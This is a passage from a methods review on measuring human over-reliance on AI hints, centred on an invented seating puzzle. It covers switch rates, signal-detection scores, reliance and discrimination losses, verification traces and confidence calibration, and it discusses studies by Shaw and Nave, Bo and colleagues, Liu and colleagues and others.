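| Total correct (of 200) | 134 | 136 |

The warning reduces the share of right answers that people give up from 35% to 20%, so they keep 18 more. But it also makes people reject good advice, so they correct 16 fewer wrong answers. The total number of right answers therefore rises by only two.

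The effect of this trade depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Suppose the four percentages stay the same, but participants start with the right answer and get wrong advice in only 20 of the 200 cases, and start with a wrong answer and get right advice in the other 180. The total would then fall from 139 without the warning to 106 with it. An experiment in which half the hints are wrong can therefore make a warning look harmless when it would do damage with a more reliable assistant.

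Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found a similar trade-off with real participants. They recruited 400 people, who answered two difficult LSAT logical-reasoning questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw prepared advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad. It was final-answer advice with an explanation, and each participant saw one of four versions:

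- The control version recommended an answer and explained it.
- The disclaimer version added a sentence telling people to verify the information.
- The highlighting version marked in red or pink the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The implicit version argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the last step.

The implicit version is the most like a hint, although it still gave people nearly the whole argument.

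For LSAT questions, Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. They calculated how often people followed helpful advice and how often they rejected unhelpful advice. They also divided the rate of following helpful advice by the rate of following unhelpful advice and called the result the appropriate reliance ratio. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both kinds of advice equally often.

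| Version | Followed helpful advice | Rejected unhelpful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers clearly helped people reject unhelpful advice. They also seemed to make people follow less of the helpful advice, though these drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio (p = 0.04). Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the versions.

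The disclaimer result is promising but tentative. Bo and colleagues compared three versions with the control on three scores, each calculated once for the LSAT and at three thresholds for the jars. With these 36 comparisons, a p-value of 0.04 is fairly likely to occur somewhere by chance. The LSAT result also comes from only two questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars.

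The jars needed a different score because people can move part of the way towards a number. The weight of advice is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). Someone who first guesses 300, sees advice of 500 and changes to 400 has a weight of 0.5. Bo and colleagues found reliance in 79.7% of trials when they counted any movement towards the advice, but in 32.7% when they required a nearly complete move. None of the versions improved the ratio at any threshold. At the loosest threshold, the implicit answer raised the rejection of unhelpful advice from 15% to 43% but cut the use of helpful advice from 91% to 67%.

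Their score for rejecting unhelpful advice, relative self-reliance, differs slightly from the one defined earlier. It includes people whose first answer was wrong and who then saw a different wrong answer. Switching to that answer counts as over-reliance, even though the person is wrong either way. People got only 36% of the LSAT questions right at first, so such cases must have been common.

The ratio can also mislead. In the invented example, it rises from 2.0 to 2.5 when the warning is added (0.70 ÷ 0.35, then 0.50 ÷ 0.20), although people gain only two correct answers. Someone who follows 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2, the same as someone who follows 100% and 50%. A paper that reports the ratio should also give both rates.

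### Time pressure, pay and feedback

Shaw and Nave followed the experiment described in the first section with two more of the same kind. In the second, 485 people could use the chatbot for every item except one, which the researchers placed at random to measure unaided accuracy. Some people had 30 seconds per item, and others had no time limit. If time ran out, the answer counted as wrong.

People who opened the chat followed the faulty answer 74.6% of the time with no time limit and 72.3% of the time under time pressure, so time pressure didn't make them noticeably more likely to follow bad advice. In an analysis that pooled all three experiments, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points without AI and by 11.3 points when the AI was faulty. The drop with faulty advice therefore seems to come from the time limit rather than from greater reliance on the AI.

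The pooled analysis, which covered 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, also shows why researchers should separate rejecting an answer from solving the problem. When people opened the chat and it was faulty, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and answered correctly in 19.7%, and rejected it but answered wrongly in 7.1%. Under time pressure, they rejected it and answered correctly in 6.2% of cases and rejected it but answered wrongly in 13.8%, so most people who rejected the faulty answer still got the item wrong.

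Shaw and Nave call the first outcome "cognitive surrender" and the second "cognitive offloading". The data don't fully support these names, because people count as having surrendered even if they checked the faulty answer and missed the error, or had already thought of the same wrong answer.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every item whether they were right. The others got neither. The bonus and feedback together raised the rejection of faulty answers from 20.0% to 42.3% and the use of correct answers from 87.6% to 92.2%, so people weren't just rejecting everything more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the feedback, which would also have revealed that the chatbot was unreliable.

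There is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the accuracy lost to faulty advice, even though people who received them rejected more than twice as many faulty answers. People without pay and feedback got 42.4% of the unaided items right and 30.7% right when the AI was faulty, a loss of 11.7 points. With pay and feedback, the figures were 64.2% and 45.5%, a loss of 18.7 points. The increase could easily be due to chance, because each person answered only one item without AI.

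Both results can be true because people who try harder solve more items alone, so each faulty answer they accept is more likely to replace a correct one. The rejection rate measures how people respond to a faulty answer, and the loss measures how much worse they do with the AI than alone.

### How much harm the faulty answers did

The same difference matters for their first experiment, where people followed the faulty answer on 79.8% of the faulty trials in which they opened the chat. Some of them would have given the same tempting answer unaided (see the first section), so this figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people.

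People answered 31.5% of faulty trials correctly, compared with 45.8% in the control group, an average loss of 14.3 points. But they opened the chat on only 52.8% of faulty trials. If it affected accuracy only when they opened it, the loss on those trials was 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 points. For every 100 times people opened the faulty chat, they followed it about 80 times and, by this estimate, gave about 27 fewer correct answers than they would have without it.

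This calculation assumes that having a chatbot available doesn't affect people who leave it closed. But someone who knows that help is one click away may think less hard, even without clicking. In that case, part of the 14.3-point loss happened on trials where the chat stayed closed, and the 27-point estimate is too high. The estimate is too low if the chatbot's presence made those people try harder.

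Shaw and Nave's published figures allow a rough test of the assumption. On faulty trials, people who opened the chat could be right only if they rejected its answer, which they did 20.2% of the time. Overall accuracy on these trials was 31.5%, so even if every rejection led to a correct answer, accuracy with the chat closed must have been at least 44%. On trials where the chatbot was right, people opened it 54.4% of the time and followed it on 92.7% of those. Overall accuracy was 71.0%, so accuracy with the chat closed can't have been above about 45%.

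People who left the chat closed couldn't know whether its hint would have been right or wrong, so their accuracy should be about the same in both cases. The two limits imply an accuracy of around 45%, close to the control group's 45.8%. This estimate is uncertain by several points because of sampling error, but the match gives the assumption some support.

This isn't proof, because people chose when to open the chat. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking used it less, and they might have scored above average without AI. If so, a result of 45% could include a small loss from having the chatbot available.

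The later experiments have the same problem. In the second, Shaw and Nave found no significant difference between the accuracy of people who used the chatbot at most once and accuracy on the items without AI. Without a time limit, the odds ratio was 1.30, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 2.03, which includes both a moderate loss and a large benefit. These people had also chosen to avoid the chatbot, and some had opened it once.

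A puzzle experiment could test the assumption directly by making hints so expensive for one randomly chosen group that hardly anyone asks for them. If that group did worse than people without a hint button, the likely reason would be that help was available. When hints appear automatically, everyone sees them, so the researcher doesn't need the assumption.

### Estimating reliance without a first answer

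Many experiments show the advice from the start, so they have no first answers from which to calculate a switch rate. Berger and colleagues estimate it from a control group instead. For each case, they calculate how many people in the control group disagreed with the AI, since only those people could have changed their minds. They then look at how much more often people agreed with the AI when they saw its advice:

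Estimated acceptance rate = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A is the share of people with advice who gave the AI's answer, and C is the share of people without advice who gave that answer. If 50% of people who see the faulty hint put Anna and Ben in seats 3 and 4, compared with 20% of the control group, the estimate is (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 37.5%, the same as the switch rate in the example at the start of this section.

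The method assumes that the two groups are alike, which random assignment ensures, and that the hint never puts people off an answer they would otherwise have given. The second assumption may fail, because a participant who was about to put Anna and Ben in seats 3 and 4 could see the hint, become suspicious and check clue 4. If the hint led some people to reject the wrong answer and others to adopt it, the estimate would be too low.

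Berger and colleagues also set the rate to zero for any case where people moved away from the advice, which can make reliance look higher than it was. If advice had no effect, chance would make some estimates slightly positive and others slightly negative. Replacing the negative values with zero would leave an average above zero. With small groups for each puzzle, it is safer to keep the negative values and average over all the puzzles.

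The formula also gives a range for Shaw and Nave's first experiment, in which participants followed 79.8% of the faulty answers they opened. In the control group, 54.2% of unaided answers were wrong. If people who opened the chat would otherwise have answered like the control group, at most 54.2% of them would have given the tempting answer anyway. The estimated acceptance rate among those who would have answered differently is then at least 56%, and it would approach 80% if almost nobody gave the tempting answer unaided.

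### Telling good hints from bad

The rates so far come in pairs, one for faulty hints and one for correct ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect signals in noise, converts each pair into two more informative numbers. One measures how well people tell faulty hints from correct ones, and the other how readily they reject hints in general.

In this model, every hint gives the participant some feeling of suspicion. Faulty hints feel more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The participant rejects a hint when the feeling passes a certain threshold. If H is the share of faulty hints that people reject and F is the share of correct hints that they reject, then:

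- Sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, about 0.84 for 80% and about −0.84 for 20%. A d' of 0 means people reject faulty and correct hints equally often, and a higher d' means they are better at telling the two apart. People tend to accept hints when c is positive and reject them when it is negative.

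In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chat rejected 20.2% of the faulty answers and 7.3% of the correct ones. That gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.62 and a criterion (c) of about 1.14. Faulty answers seemed only slightly more suspicious to people than correct ones, and people rejected an answer only when they were very suspicious of it. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion, they would have rejected about 62% of the faulty answers, but also about 38% of the correct ones.

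The table applies the same formulas to the other experiments and to the invented warning.

| Data | Faulty advice rejected | Correct advice rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Same experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 1.22 | 0.81 |
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT, control | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Same questions, highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
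| Same questions, disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Invented example, no warning | 65% | 30% | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Invented example, warning | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | −0.42 |

Pay and feedback mostly improved people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Highlighting mostly made them reject more advice, both right and wrong. The invented warning did the same and slightly reduced sensitivity, even though the reliance ratio improved. The disclaimer seems to have improved sensitivity, but the earlier doubts about that result still apply.

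In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people chose when to open the chat, so the scores cover only the people who opened it and the items they opened it for. The comparison between right and wrong answers is still fair, because people couldn't tell which they would get before opening the chat. But the scores may not apply to people who are shown every hint automatically. They also include cases where the person already had the chatbot's answer in mind and didn't need persuading.

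Berger and colleagues use the same approach but count only cases where people disagreed with the AI. Across their ten datasets, people accepted 34% of correct advice and rejected 80% of incorrect advice. This gives a similarly low d' of about 0.43 and a c of about −0.63, which means these people were too reluctant to take advice, unlike Shaw and Nave's participants, who were too willing. Part of this difference comes from which cases each study counts, since people who already agree with an AI are likely to "accept" its answer. The tasks also differed, and people in Shaw and Nave's experiments had asked for the advice.

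Anyone comparing criterion values across papers should check which response counts as a hit in each. Berger and colleagues count accepting correct advice as a hit, whereas in the formulas above a hit is rejecting a faulty hint. Sensitivity is the same either way, but the criterion changes sign. Under Berger and colleagues' convention, it would be +0.63 for their own data and −1.14 for Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

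Scoring individuals is harder. The formula doesn't give a usable score when a rate is 0% or 100%, which will happen often if each person sees only two faulty hints. It's better to estimate sensitivity for a whole group, using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between puzzles.

### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

Signal detection measures how people respond to hints but not how many correct answers they lose. Guo and colleagues' framework measures this loss by comparing a real participant with an imaginary, perfectly rational one. The rational participant sees the problem, the real participant's first answer and the AI's advice, then chooses between the two answers.

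The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. Over-reliance, as in the first section, is a level above the rational decision-maker's, and under-reliance is a level below it. But someone can have exactly the right level and still follow the AI in the wrong cases. So Guo and colleagues divide the lost score into two parts:

- **Reliance loss** comes from following the AI too often or too rarely.
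- **Discrimination loss** comes from following it in the wrong cases.

To separate them, they calculate the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the participant did. The reliance loss is the gap between a perfect score and this best score, and the discrimination loss is the gap between this best score and the participant's actual score. They divide both losses by the most that combining the two sources could gain, which is the rational decision-maker's score minus the higher of the scores from always keeping the first answer and always following the AI.

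The invented warning is a useful test. A rational decision-maker would get all 200 cases right by following the AI only in the 80 cases where it was right, which is a reliance level of 40%. Always keeping the first answer would give 120 correct answers, and always following the AI would give 80. Combining the two could therefore add at most 80 correct answers (200 − 120) to what always keeping the first answer would give.

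Without the warning, people gave up 42 right answers for wrong advice and accepted 56 pieces of right advice. Assuming everyone else kept their first answer, people followed the AI in 98 of 200 cases (49%), which is over-reliance because its advice was right in only 80. Someone who followed it 98 times could at best accept all 80 right pieces of advice and 18 wrong ones, and get 182 answers correct. People got 134. The reliance loss is (200 − 182) ÷ 80, or 0.23, and the discrimination loss is (182 − 134) ÷ 80, or 0.60.

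With the warning, people followed the AI in 64 cases, or 32%, so they went from relying on it slightly too much to slightly too little. The best possible score at that level of reliance is 184, and they got 136. The reliance loss is 0.20. The discrimination loss is still 0.60, so people were no better at working out which advice to follow.

Most of the loss here comes from following the wrong hints, so it would make more sense to help people check each hint, perhaps by showing which clues it depends on. Telling people how often the assistant is right might help if most of the loss came from relying on it too much or too little.

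The framework fits logic puzzles well in one way, because the researcher knows the right answer and doesn't have to estimate what a rational person would conclude from uncertain evidence. But it lets the rational decision-maker choose only between the participant's first answer and the AI's. In a puzzle, someone can reject both and work out the right answer, so a good participant could beat the framework's supposed maximum when both are wrong. The framework also assumes that the rational decision-maker checks everything without spending any time or effort. A participant who accepts a hint to save two minutes loses points on this scale, even if the time was worth more to them than the correct answer.

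## Finding out whether people checked the hints

The scores in the previous section are based on people's answers, but people can follow or reject a hint with or without checking it. The table gives an example of each combination for the hint "Eve takes seat 1", shown when Dan is already in seat 5.

| | Follows the hint | Rejects the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks it** | Rereads clue 5, sees that Eve is to the left of Dan, and leaves her in seat 1 | Fills in Cara, Anna and Ben, notices that Cara is beside Eve, and takes Eve out |
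| **Doesn't check it** | Puts Eve in seat 1 and moves on | Dislikes chatbots and ignores whatever the assistant suggests |

Correct hints can identify the person who rejects every hint. But both people who followed the faulty hint will probably accept a correct one too, so telling them apart requires measuring directly whether each of them checked the hint.

### Which clues a check requires

Researchers who study automation have also had to find out whether people checked the advice they were given. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had engineering students supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The program hid tank levels, flow rates and other readings until the student clicked on them, and then showed each one for ten seconds, so the log recorded which readings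 each student had opened.

The researchers also defined which readings a student should open to verify each diagnosis. The verification score is the share of those readings that the student opened before ordering the repair. It runs from 0, for no checking, to 1, for a complete check.

On the first nine faults, where the aid was right, students opened an average of 60% of the relevant readings. The aid's diagnosis of the last fault was wrong, and 74% of the students followed it. Those who caught the error had opened 89% of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who missed it. Only about six of the 23 students in the analysis caught the error, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Still, the gap suggests that a puzzle study should also record how often people check correct hints, since this may predict how they respond to a wrong one.

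About one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tried to find out how this happens. They ran a similar simulation with 88 students. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, and the simulation stopped as soon as the student accepted or rejected it. The students then had to say what the aid had proposed, which readings they had checked and how those readings related to one another.

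Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them seemed to have taken in little of what they saw. The remaining student may have noticed the contradiction and discounted it. Eleven people are too few to estimate how common each pattern is, but opening a clue clearly doesn't guarantee that someone understood it.

To adapt the score to a puzzle, researchers list the clues that together prove a given hint wrong. With Dan in seat 5, refuting the hint "Eve takes seat 1" requires clues 1, 2 and 4, because Eve could still sit there if any one of them were missing. A participant who opens clues 2 and 5 after seeing the hint has consulted one of the three required clues and scores 0.33.

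The program that tests each puzzle for a single solution can also produce this list. It removes the clues one at a time, putting a clue back if the hint becomes possible without it, and the clues left at the end are the required ones. Some hints will have more than one such set, and for those the fairest score uses the set the participant came closest to completing.

The clues needed to check a hint can differ between its correct and faulty versions. Clue 4 alone refutes the faulty hint "Anna and Ben take seats 3 and 4", but proving the correct hint, that they take seats 2 and 3, requires clues 1, 2 and 4. Someone who opens only clue 4 would therefore score 1 on the faulty version and 0.33 on the correct one. Recording whether people opened clue 4 is a better way to compare the two versions.

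People may also look for errors in ways the list doesn't anticipate. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models about how they find mistakes in a model's reasoning. Some looked first at the overall plan, others at key assumptions or results, and one at passages where the model repeated itself. A participant in the seating puzzle could never open clue 4 but reread clue 2, see that it doesn't mention Eve, and distrust the reason given for putting Anna and Ben in seats 3 and 4. The researcher should count that as a check too, although it only casts doubt on the reason and doesn't prove the seats wrong.

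A more serious difference is that the spacecraft's life-support readings change, while the puzzle's clues stay the same. The students had to look again to know the current readings, but a participant who read clue 4 a minute earlier may remember it and reject the hint without opening anything. That participant would score 0 despite having checked the hint properly. A high score is therefore better evidence that someone tried to check than a low score is that they didn't.

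### What each trace can show

To record which clues people return to, the program has to cover the clues and reveal each one on a click. The extra clicks make checking more work, so people may check less. The researcher can measure that effect by showing a random group the same puzzles with every clue visible. If that group follows fewer faulty hints, the covers caused some of the other group's over-reliance. An eye tracker makes the covers unnecessary but is harder to use outside a laboratory.

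When a participant enters a hint's claim and then undoes it, the steps in between help show whether they checked the hint. Opening clue 4 just before clearing Anna and Ben from seats 3 and 4 is strong evidence of a successful check. A participant who clears the seats two seconds after filling them may just be correcting a slip. People who check a hint in their heads or on paper won't make these entries.

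A very short time between the hint and the entry is the easiest to interpret. Someone who makes an entry three seconds after an 18-word hint probably didn't check it, because hardly anyone can read the hint and work through its consequences that quickly. A 40-second pause is harder to interpret, since the person could be checking carefully, struggling with another part of the puzzle or looking at their phone. People can also differ in how much they check without clearly differing in how long they take. In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, students who had encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of a long session later opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among those who hadn't, but the time they took did not differ significantly.

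Some follow-up questions are better evidence of checking than others. A participant who asks "Why?" may doubt the hint or just be curious. One who asks "Doesn't clue 4 rule that out?" has compared the hint with a clue, but may still accept the hint.

A browser can record when someone leaves the page, but not what they do next. In a task about facts, someone who leaves may be using a search engine to check the assistant's claims. A puzzle contains everything needed to check a hint, so a participant who leaves is more likely to be distracted or asking another chatbot for the solution. The researcher should separately report trials in which the participant left the page, because a participant who rejected a hint may have relied on another chatbot's answer.

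If people can choose when to ask for a hint, the researcher can also calculate the share of time each person worked alone, which is the time before the first request divided by the total time on the puzzle. The two Irvine studies of skill development recorded a measure of this kind. It gives some indication of effort before the hint, but it can be misleading as a sign of checking, because time spent checking the hint lowers the share. Suppose two people each ask after 30 seconds. One copies the hint and finishes ten seconds later, so the share is 75%. The other spends 70 seconds comparing the hint with the clues, so the share is only 30%. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the seconds before and after the request separately.

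### Five patterns in clicks and keystrokes

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu and colleagues tried to link traces like these to over-reliance. They asked 77 people from two universities to complete three tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave them planted misinformation rather than hints about steps. Participants had up to 15 minutes for each half of the first task and up to 15 minutes for each of the other two tasks.

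- In the quiz, people ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in the desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and defended it with plausible reasons.
- In the summary task, they condensed a 700-word science article. The chatbot's version changed 11 details.
- In the travel task, they planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had 20 false details to offer, such as wrong admission prices and places that weren't in the city.

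To score over-reliance on the quiz, the researchers measured how far each person's ranking was from the experts' ranking, with and without the chatbot. They subtracted the distance without the chatbot from the distance with it, then rescaled the differences so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1. For the other two tasks, the score was the share of planted errors that appeared in the final text.

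Both scores have weaknesses. A quiz score of 0 goes to whoever had the lowest difference in the sample, and that person may still have accepted something false. In the other tasks, someone who wrote a very short summary would leave out many of the planted errors without having noticed them.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses of more than three seconds. The researchers cut each session into overlapping segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network to group similar ones. They found 154 groups, of which 54 passed their tests of consistency and 18 had clearly high or low over-reliance scores. They described five patterns from typical segments.

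| Behaviour | Task | With high over-reliance | With low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Travel | Five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph | One to three times a minute, sometimes followed by edits |
| Reading the task first | Summary and travel | Not found | Scrolling and pausing on the task page near the start |
| Returning to the chatbot | Quiz | A look at the chatbot for each item ranked | One look, then several items ranked without it |
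| Moving around the text | Summary | Fast scrolling, then one long copy or paste | Small edits at particular places |
| Pausing before a prompt | Quiz | A long pause, then typing and deleting a message to the chatbot | Not found |

The copying patterns are the least surprising, because someone who pastes a whole paragraph also pastes any errors in it. Copying here is therefore partly over-reliance itself rather than a separate sign of it.

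Early reading is the closest available evidence on working before asking for help. It appeared about 16 or 17 seconds into the two tasks, and never in a group with high over-reliance. Some people with low over-reliance scores also wrote that they had an outline or idea before they used the chatbot. But nobody was randomly assigned to read first, so careful people may both read early and avoid over-relying on the chatbot.

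Pausing before a prompt is the most useful pattern for a hint experiment because it shows doubt that had no effect. Nine people showed this pattern. Their messages to the chatbot included objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and one participant reported raising disagreements and being convinced by its answers. A researcher who counted follow-up questions as verification would have classed these people as careful. In a seating puzzle, the same doubt might end differently, since the participant can settle it by checking the clues.

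The number of segments overstates the evidence for all five patterns. Segments started one second apart, so neighbouring ones shared most of their content, and each was assigned the person's score for the whole task. Many similar segments can therefore come from a few people. For example, the pattern of returning to the chatbot for each item came from seven participants.

Liu and colleagues used the clicks to infer how participants were thinking. They interpreted fast copying as quick, intuitive thinking and fine editing as slower analysis, then compared this with what participants wrote afterwards about their strategies. Those accounts were sometimes vague or described general attitudes to the chatbot. Time pressure, low motivation or lack of knowledge could also produce the same behaviour in someone who didn't particularly trust the chatbot. The researchers say they have too little data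 to build a model that predicts over-reliance, so the patterns can help others decide what to record but can't be used to classify individuals.

### Asking people to find the error

A more direct approach is to show people the assistant's reasoning and ask whether it contains an error, as *Critical or Compliant?* did with moral arguments. Researchers can also ask where the error is.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked both in one question. Their 50 participants, recruited in university classes, judged GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual questions or symbolic and logical problems. One type of logical problem involves putting five objects in order, as in the seating puzzle. The researchers took examples of reasoning that reached the right answer and changed some so that each contained exactly one error, either a wrong calculation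 or a false premise. Participants picked the step most likely to be wrong, or chose "No error" or "I cannot determine".

Each person saw the same problem in six formats, some with an error and some without. The table gives the number of responses for each format. Choosing "I cannot determine" counts as noticing an error, and the third column covers only people who picked a particular step.

| Format of the reasoning | Noticed the error | Picked the right step | False alarms on correct reasoning |
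|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| A plan, then its execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| A series of smaller problems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| A general template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
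| All formats | 163 of 173 | 109 of 153 | 32 of 227 |

People noticed 94% of the errors and wrongly flagged 14% of the correct reasoning. That is a signal-detection sensitivity (d') of about 2.6, far higher than in any of the reliance experiments in the previous section. But they picked the right step in only 109 of the 173 cases with an error, or 63%. In only 43 of those 109 did they also choose the right type of error from a list. None of the 12 who found the faulty step in the plan format chose the right type, which may mean the types were hard to tell apart.

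The 94% is probably too high an estimate of what people would notice in a single hint. Participants saw the same problem six times, so they could compare the versions, and a number that appeared in only one of them would stand out. They were also told in the question to consider errors. Someone solving the seating puzzle sees only one hint and gets no reminder to look for mistakes.

People did not always prefer the format that helped them most. Thirteen chose the plan format as the most helpful overall and 11 chose plain steps, but people who named a step as wrong were right 21 times out of 22 with plain steps and 12 times out of 21 with plans. That gap is hard to attribute to chance, though the errors in the plans may also have been harder to spot. The difference in false alarms, 5 of 26 against 2 of 26, could easily be chance.

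A hint usually has only one step, so a puzzle study needs a different question about where the error is. The researcher can ask which clue the hint breaks, as in the pilot, or whether the error is in the seating or in the reason given for it. If a puzzle comes with several hints, the researcher can ask participants which hint was the first wrong one.

### Letting people raise the error themselves

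Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used a less leading method in the earlier experiment on AI-written plans. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained one planted error each, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, errors included. Participants then wrote feedback for the AI and could earn a bonus if it was good. The researchers coded whether the feedback identified the planted error and, on the two tasks without errors, whether participants wrongly rejected the AI's work.

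Participants who describe the error unprompted have almost certainly found it, but others may notice an irrelevant step and not think it worth mentioning. The open-ended question therefore tends to underestimate how many participants notice errors.

Before writing the feedback, some participants had to answer questions designed to make them think. One group identified an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked to proceed. The assumptions group had the lowest rate of missed errors and the group that considered a changed step had the highest, and the difference between the two was significant. Neither differed significantly from the control group in these simple comparisons.

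The paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups in the opposite order from the simple comparison. In the model, the assumptions group was the least accurate, with less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. In the simple comparison, people were less accurate on tasks with errors, but in the model they were more accurate on them. The model may have predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, which would explain these reversals. If so, the assumptions question did help compared with the control group. Until someone checks how the feedback was coded, the experiment is a useful example of how to measure detection but weak evidence about which question improves it.

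### When asking makes people look

Once participants have answered any of these questions, such as "Does this hint contain an error?", they will probably read later hints more suspiciously. The study then measures how well people find errors when they are looking for them, which may be much better than in ordinary use.

In pilots, Liu and colleagues asked participants to describe their thoughts while they worked. Participants stopped talking when nobody was supervising them, and supervision increased their mental load. When participants labelled their actions afterwards, they often listed what they had done rather than why. The researchers also left out confidence ratings during the tasks, for fear of changing the behaviour they wanted to measure.

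One remedy is to ask only at the end, when the question can't affect how people treat later hints. Reichenbach and colleagues stopped their simulation in a way that would suit a puzzle study. They had told everyone to expect five blocks of work, so nobody could guess when the critical fault would come. A puzzle program could stop straight after the last faulty hint and ask what the hint claimed, which clues the participant compared it with and what they found. People would still remember the details, but each person would give only one such account.

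Asking participants about the whole session at the end is easier but less reliable. People forget which hints they doubted, and the question suggests that some hints were wrong. It helps to show a few hints again, both correct and faulty, and ask what the participant thought of each one at the time. Even then, someone who spots an error only on the second viewing may believe they noticed it the first time.

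The other remedy is to put the question to a separate group. Suppose 100 people solve the puzzle with the faulty Anna-and-Ben hint, and 50 of them submit an answer that contains its claim. Another 100 see the same hint under the same time limit, and 80 of them report an error and name a clue that exposes it. At most 50 people in the first group avoided the error, though 80 would probably have found it if asked. So about 30 or more either didn't look closely enough or saw the error and followed the hint anyway. Part of the gap may arise because the second group didn't have to solve the puzzle and so had more time to check. A third group that solves the puzzle and also answers the question would show how large that part is.

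## Measuring whether trust matches the quality of the hints

A questionnaire in a hint experiment can ask about three different things:

- trust in the assistant
- confidence that a particular hint is right
- confidence in one's own answer

A participant who works out that the hint "Eve takes seat 1" breaks clue 4 should be almost certain that the hint is wrong and that their own seating order is right. They may still trust the assistant, because its previous nine hints were correct. Another participant might believe the hint, get confused about the remaining seats and doubt their own answer. If the researcher asks only how confident they are in their final answers, the researcher won't learn what either participant thought of the hint.

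### What a trust scale measures

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) describes Trust in Automation, a questionnaire Moritz Körber published in 2018. The questionnaire covers six aspects of trust: the system's reliability and competence, its predictability, the person's familiarity with it, the developers' intentions, the person's general tendency to trust automation, and overall trust.

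An average over all six would be hard to interpret in a puzzle study, because a few faulty hints will hardly change people's existing tendency to trust machines in general. The questions about reliability are the most relevant, but they can't show whether trust is justified, because no point on a five-point scale corresponds to an assistant that is right three times out of four. A researcher can instead ask for a number, such as how many of the 20 hints were right, and compare the answer with the true number.

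That number still doesn't show which hints the person believed. Two people could both say that 15 of the 20 hints were right, even though one doubted the five faulty hints and the other doubted five correct ones. To tell them apart, researchers need a rating for each hint.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose participants rate each hint from 0% (certainly wrong) to 100% (certainly right). Two simple measures follow from the ratings:

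- **Calibration** is mean confidence minus the share of hints that were right. A positive result means overconfidence, and zero means that confidence was correct on average.
- **Discrimination** is mean confidence in the right hints minus mean confidence in the wrong ones.

Suppose 75% of the hints are right, and a person's confidence averages 80% for right hints and 70% for wrong ones. Their mean confidence is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 70% = 77.5%, only 2.5 points above the share of hints that are right. Their calibration is nearly perfect, but they barely distinguish right hints from wrong ones.

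Averages hide how much the ratings overlap. The person in the example might have rated eight hints like this:

| Hints | Ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Six right | 50%, 70%, 80%, 80%, 100%, 100% | 80% |
| Two wrong | 50%, 90% | 70% |

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures the overlap. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of right hints and what share of wrong hints the person rated above it. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right hint has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Pairing each right hint in the table with each wrong one gives 12 pairs. The right hint has the higher rating in seven pairs and ties in one, so the AUC is 7.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.63.

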